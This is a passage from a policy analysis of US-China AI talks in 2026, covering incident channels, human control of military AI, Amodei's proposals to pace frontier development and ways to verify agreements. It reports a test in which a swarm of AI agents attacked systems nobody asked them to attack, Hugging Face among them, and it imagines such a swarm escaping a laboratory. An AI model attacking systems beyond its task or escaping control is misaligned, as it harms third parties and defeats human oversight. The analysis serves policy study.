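The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese text used "in November 2026". The word "next" implies that both governments counted the talks before the Washington summit as an earlier round.

It isn't clear that the November round took place. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the AsiaOne report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, so officials could count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. That would satisfy the agreement's wording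 but be a poor substitute for a working meeting of specialists. The September talks remain the best evidence that the dialogue exists in practice.

### What would count as an incident?

Neither government has published a definition. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

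The channel might be useful after an accident like one earlier in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might reasonably conclude that the American government was behind it. American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident.

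They would have little reason to believe the caller, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The call would be more convincing if the Americans also shared what they knew about how the agents worked and how to block them, because a real attacker wouldn't want to end its own attack. Such help can cross borders. According to Tsinghua CISS, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the swarm at Hugging Face.

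Around the time of the Geneva talks, the commentary site China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value", given the two countries' poor record with hotlines. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI accident could spread within hours, so a hotline would be useless if one side didn't answer. The September texts don't specify who must answer or how soon.

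### How much human involvement?

Bessent gave several versions of the military agreement in the same interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

The first version would have required a person to take part in each decision. The last version requires much less. Trump's order to begin the Iran campaign would have been enough to satisfy it, even if software had then chosen and struck every target without human approval.

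Even a rule requiring human involvement might not mean much. People were involved at every stage before the strike on the school in Minab, but some of them relied on the software for a check it wasn't making. A single officer working around the clock to approve the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would have had about 86 seconds for each. A useful rule would have to limit how many targets one person may approve in a day, or specify what the person must look at first.

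The promise would also be hard to keep in a war between equals. Drones in Ukraine already steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts their radio link, because they would otherwise be lost. American and Chinese commanders would face the same choice, and each would suspect the other of having switched its drones to full autonomy, since a drone that waits for permission looks exactly like one that doesn't. To prove that a person had approved each strike, each side would have to show the other its records, which would reveal a lot about how it fights.

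Still, the agreement would have some value if Xi confirmed it. It would extend the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons, and officers in both countries could cite it when arguing against handing decisions to machines. At present it would not require the United States to change its practice, because its commanders in Iran said that humans already made the final decisions.

### American companies that want to slow down

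The agreements followed a change of mood in the industry. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), gives two reasons for a slowdown. One is that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face accident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults but better skills could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

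The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also rejected competition as an excuse for recklessness that month.

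In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He praises the incident channel and wants further cooperation with China, but also wants Washington to keep its restrictions on chip exports.

If the American lead is four months, and American developers halve their pace while Chinese developers keep to theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eight months. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but gaining even one year at half pace takes two years. An American slowdown on that scale would therefore work only if China slowed down too, or if the lead were much longer to begin with. Chinese progress might slow somewhat anyway, since Chinese developers learn from American models, but nobody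 knows by how much.

Amodei relies on export controls to protect the lead, which makes his third step harder. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi was probably referring at least partly to the chip rules. The controls could give Washington something to offer in return for Chinese restraint, but Bessent describes a "very firm line" on chips and gives no sign that he would relax it in return for anything on safety.

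Amodei's November essay proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These could ease the rivalry even if they began as an American law. Hendrycks and Khoja suggested almost the same point, the complete automation of AI research, as the red line that should provoke sabotage. If Congress forbade American companies to cross that line and outside evaluators confirmed that they hadn't, Beijing would have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough. It would still wonder whether the US government had secret projects, which evaluators at private companies might never see.

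Such a law would face a president who has been reluctant to add guardrails for fear that the country would lose its lead. However, Amodei notes that the administration's White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

### How worried is Beijing?

Xi's government has called for human control of AI all autumn. In Washington, Xi urged the two countries to maintain that control and prevent AI's "misuse and abuse". A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point and called for "globally applicable rules and standards", as reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi raised human control again in Shenzhen.

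Some influential Chinese scientists go further. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". It says he has also called for attention to existential risks. The institute was founded only in June 2025.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the runaway form of recursive self-improvement. Observers disagree about how much it reflects policy. The party controls what the journal prints, so the idea has at least become acceptable in official debate. But the article doesn't commit the government to anything, and leaders who took an intelligence explosion seriously might hurry towards one instead of trying to prevent it, as Aschenbrenner argued the United States should.

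China's position also suits its interests. The country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and global rules written with Chinese help would probably restrict China less than American export controls do. The worry may still be sincere, since Chinese leaders could easily fear losing control of AI and also want to catch up. Their statements alone don't show how much they would give up for safety. Beijing would provide better evidence if it held back a capable Chinese model on safety grounds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or let foreigners check one of its commitments.

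### First steps, or cover for carrying on?

Supporters of the talks see them as a first step toward larger agreements. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with small measures, including the hotline of 1963, and limits on long-range missiles followed nine years later. Trump and Xi have added something at each meeting, and the Shenzhen summit produced a promise of an "action plan" for the whole relationship. Officials could add further measures on AI to that plan.

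Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, has a narrow subject and is useful to both. Their model is an agreement under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. China suspended those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

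The less hopeful reading is that talks let both governments look responsible while they keep competing. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Tsinghua CISS warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

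So far the evidence favours the second reading. Neither side has given up anything it wanted to keep, so the agreements reveal little about whether either would accept a real limit. In Patell and Guest's terms, a government that meant to dominate the other could have signed all of them.

The talks could still make a limit more likely by changing what each government believes. In the game-theory model, a pause can fail just because the two governments disagree about the risk of catastrophe. If American and Chinese specialists ran the same tests on their own models and saw the same worrying behaviour, the governments' estimates of that risk might move closer together. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is therefore more promising than it sounds. But better tests could also produce reassuring results, and both governments would then feel freer to race.

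An incident channel is worth having whichever reading is correct, because it might prevent an accident from turning into a war. It would be more useful in a race than in a freeze, since a race would lead to more accidents.

### Trump's objection to global rules

Trump is willing to deal with Xi on AI but not to accept global rules. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that he thought could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had already said that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. China, at least in public, wants global rules.

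A deal between just the United States and China has practical advantages, because they have most of the computing power and the best models, and two governments can agree on a text faster than twenty. But it would leave out any third country that later learned to build very powerful AI, and in the game-theory model each extra competitor makes a pause harder to sustain.

Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

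Trump and Xi have accepted something close to the first two, so Burnham could present those as an extension of their agreements. Independent checks would be new, and only they would give one government information about another that it couldn't get from a speech. Since the G20 works by consensus, the United States could block them, and it has already asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham's best chance is probably a text that lets each country choose its own checkers. That would be weaker than international inspection, but it would at least oblige governments to have checkers.

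### Next steps, from the easiest to check to the hardest

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what a state could gain by cheating. A signature is enough when cheating would gain it almost nothing, but the other side will want inspectors if it could gain a decisive lead. The table ranks some possible next steps by this potential gain, from smallest to largest.

| Next step | What a cheat could gain | Verification needed |
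|---|---|---|
| Hold the dialogue on fixed dates with the same officials | Nothing | None |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Very little | None; each side can try the methods on its own models |
| Define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it | Less embarrassment after an accident | Little; the victims of a cross-border incident would notice it |
| Agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command | A slightly faster response, at great risk to itself | Little, though almost none is possible |
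| Test each other's released models | A better reputation, by supplying a tamer version | Some; anyone can test open-weight models, but closed ones need guaranteed access |
| Require human approval of each strike | Faster attacks in a war | A lot; nobody has a good method |
| Limit how far AI may automate AI research | A growing lead | Evaluators inside the leading laboratories of both countries |
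| Cap the size of training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | A register of chips, and inspection of data centres and chip factories |

The order is approximate. Someone who doubts that AI can give a country a decisive lead would worry less about cheating on the last two and might accept lighter checks.

The first three steps need no more trust than the governments already have. Fixed dates would remove doubt about whether a session took place and make a cancellation by either side more obvious. The red lines for nuclear command could build on the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, has proposed extending that statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain.

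Testing each other's released models is a harder but still realistic step. American agencies can already download most of the best Chinese models, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but Chinese researchers can't download closed American models and may not be able to buy full access to them. Brookings lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue has to settle. Because their models are closed, the Americans would give up more in an exchange, and they would worry that testers might distil the models. The two sides could limit that risk by having testers submit a fixed set of questions on the developer's premises and take away only the scores.

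A limit on automated research is much further off. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the bank's own government. Beijing seems unlikely to let Americans work in DeepSeek's offices, or Washington to let Chinese officials work in Anthropic's. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and share their findings, but then the other would have to trust them. Even visits by the other side can fail to create trust. The United States really had closed its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet health minister was still unconvinced after touring American laboratories in 1972.

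Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The most useful thing they could do there is agree on what counts as an incident, because officials need to know what to report before they can use the channel properly, and such an agreement would need no inspectors.
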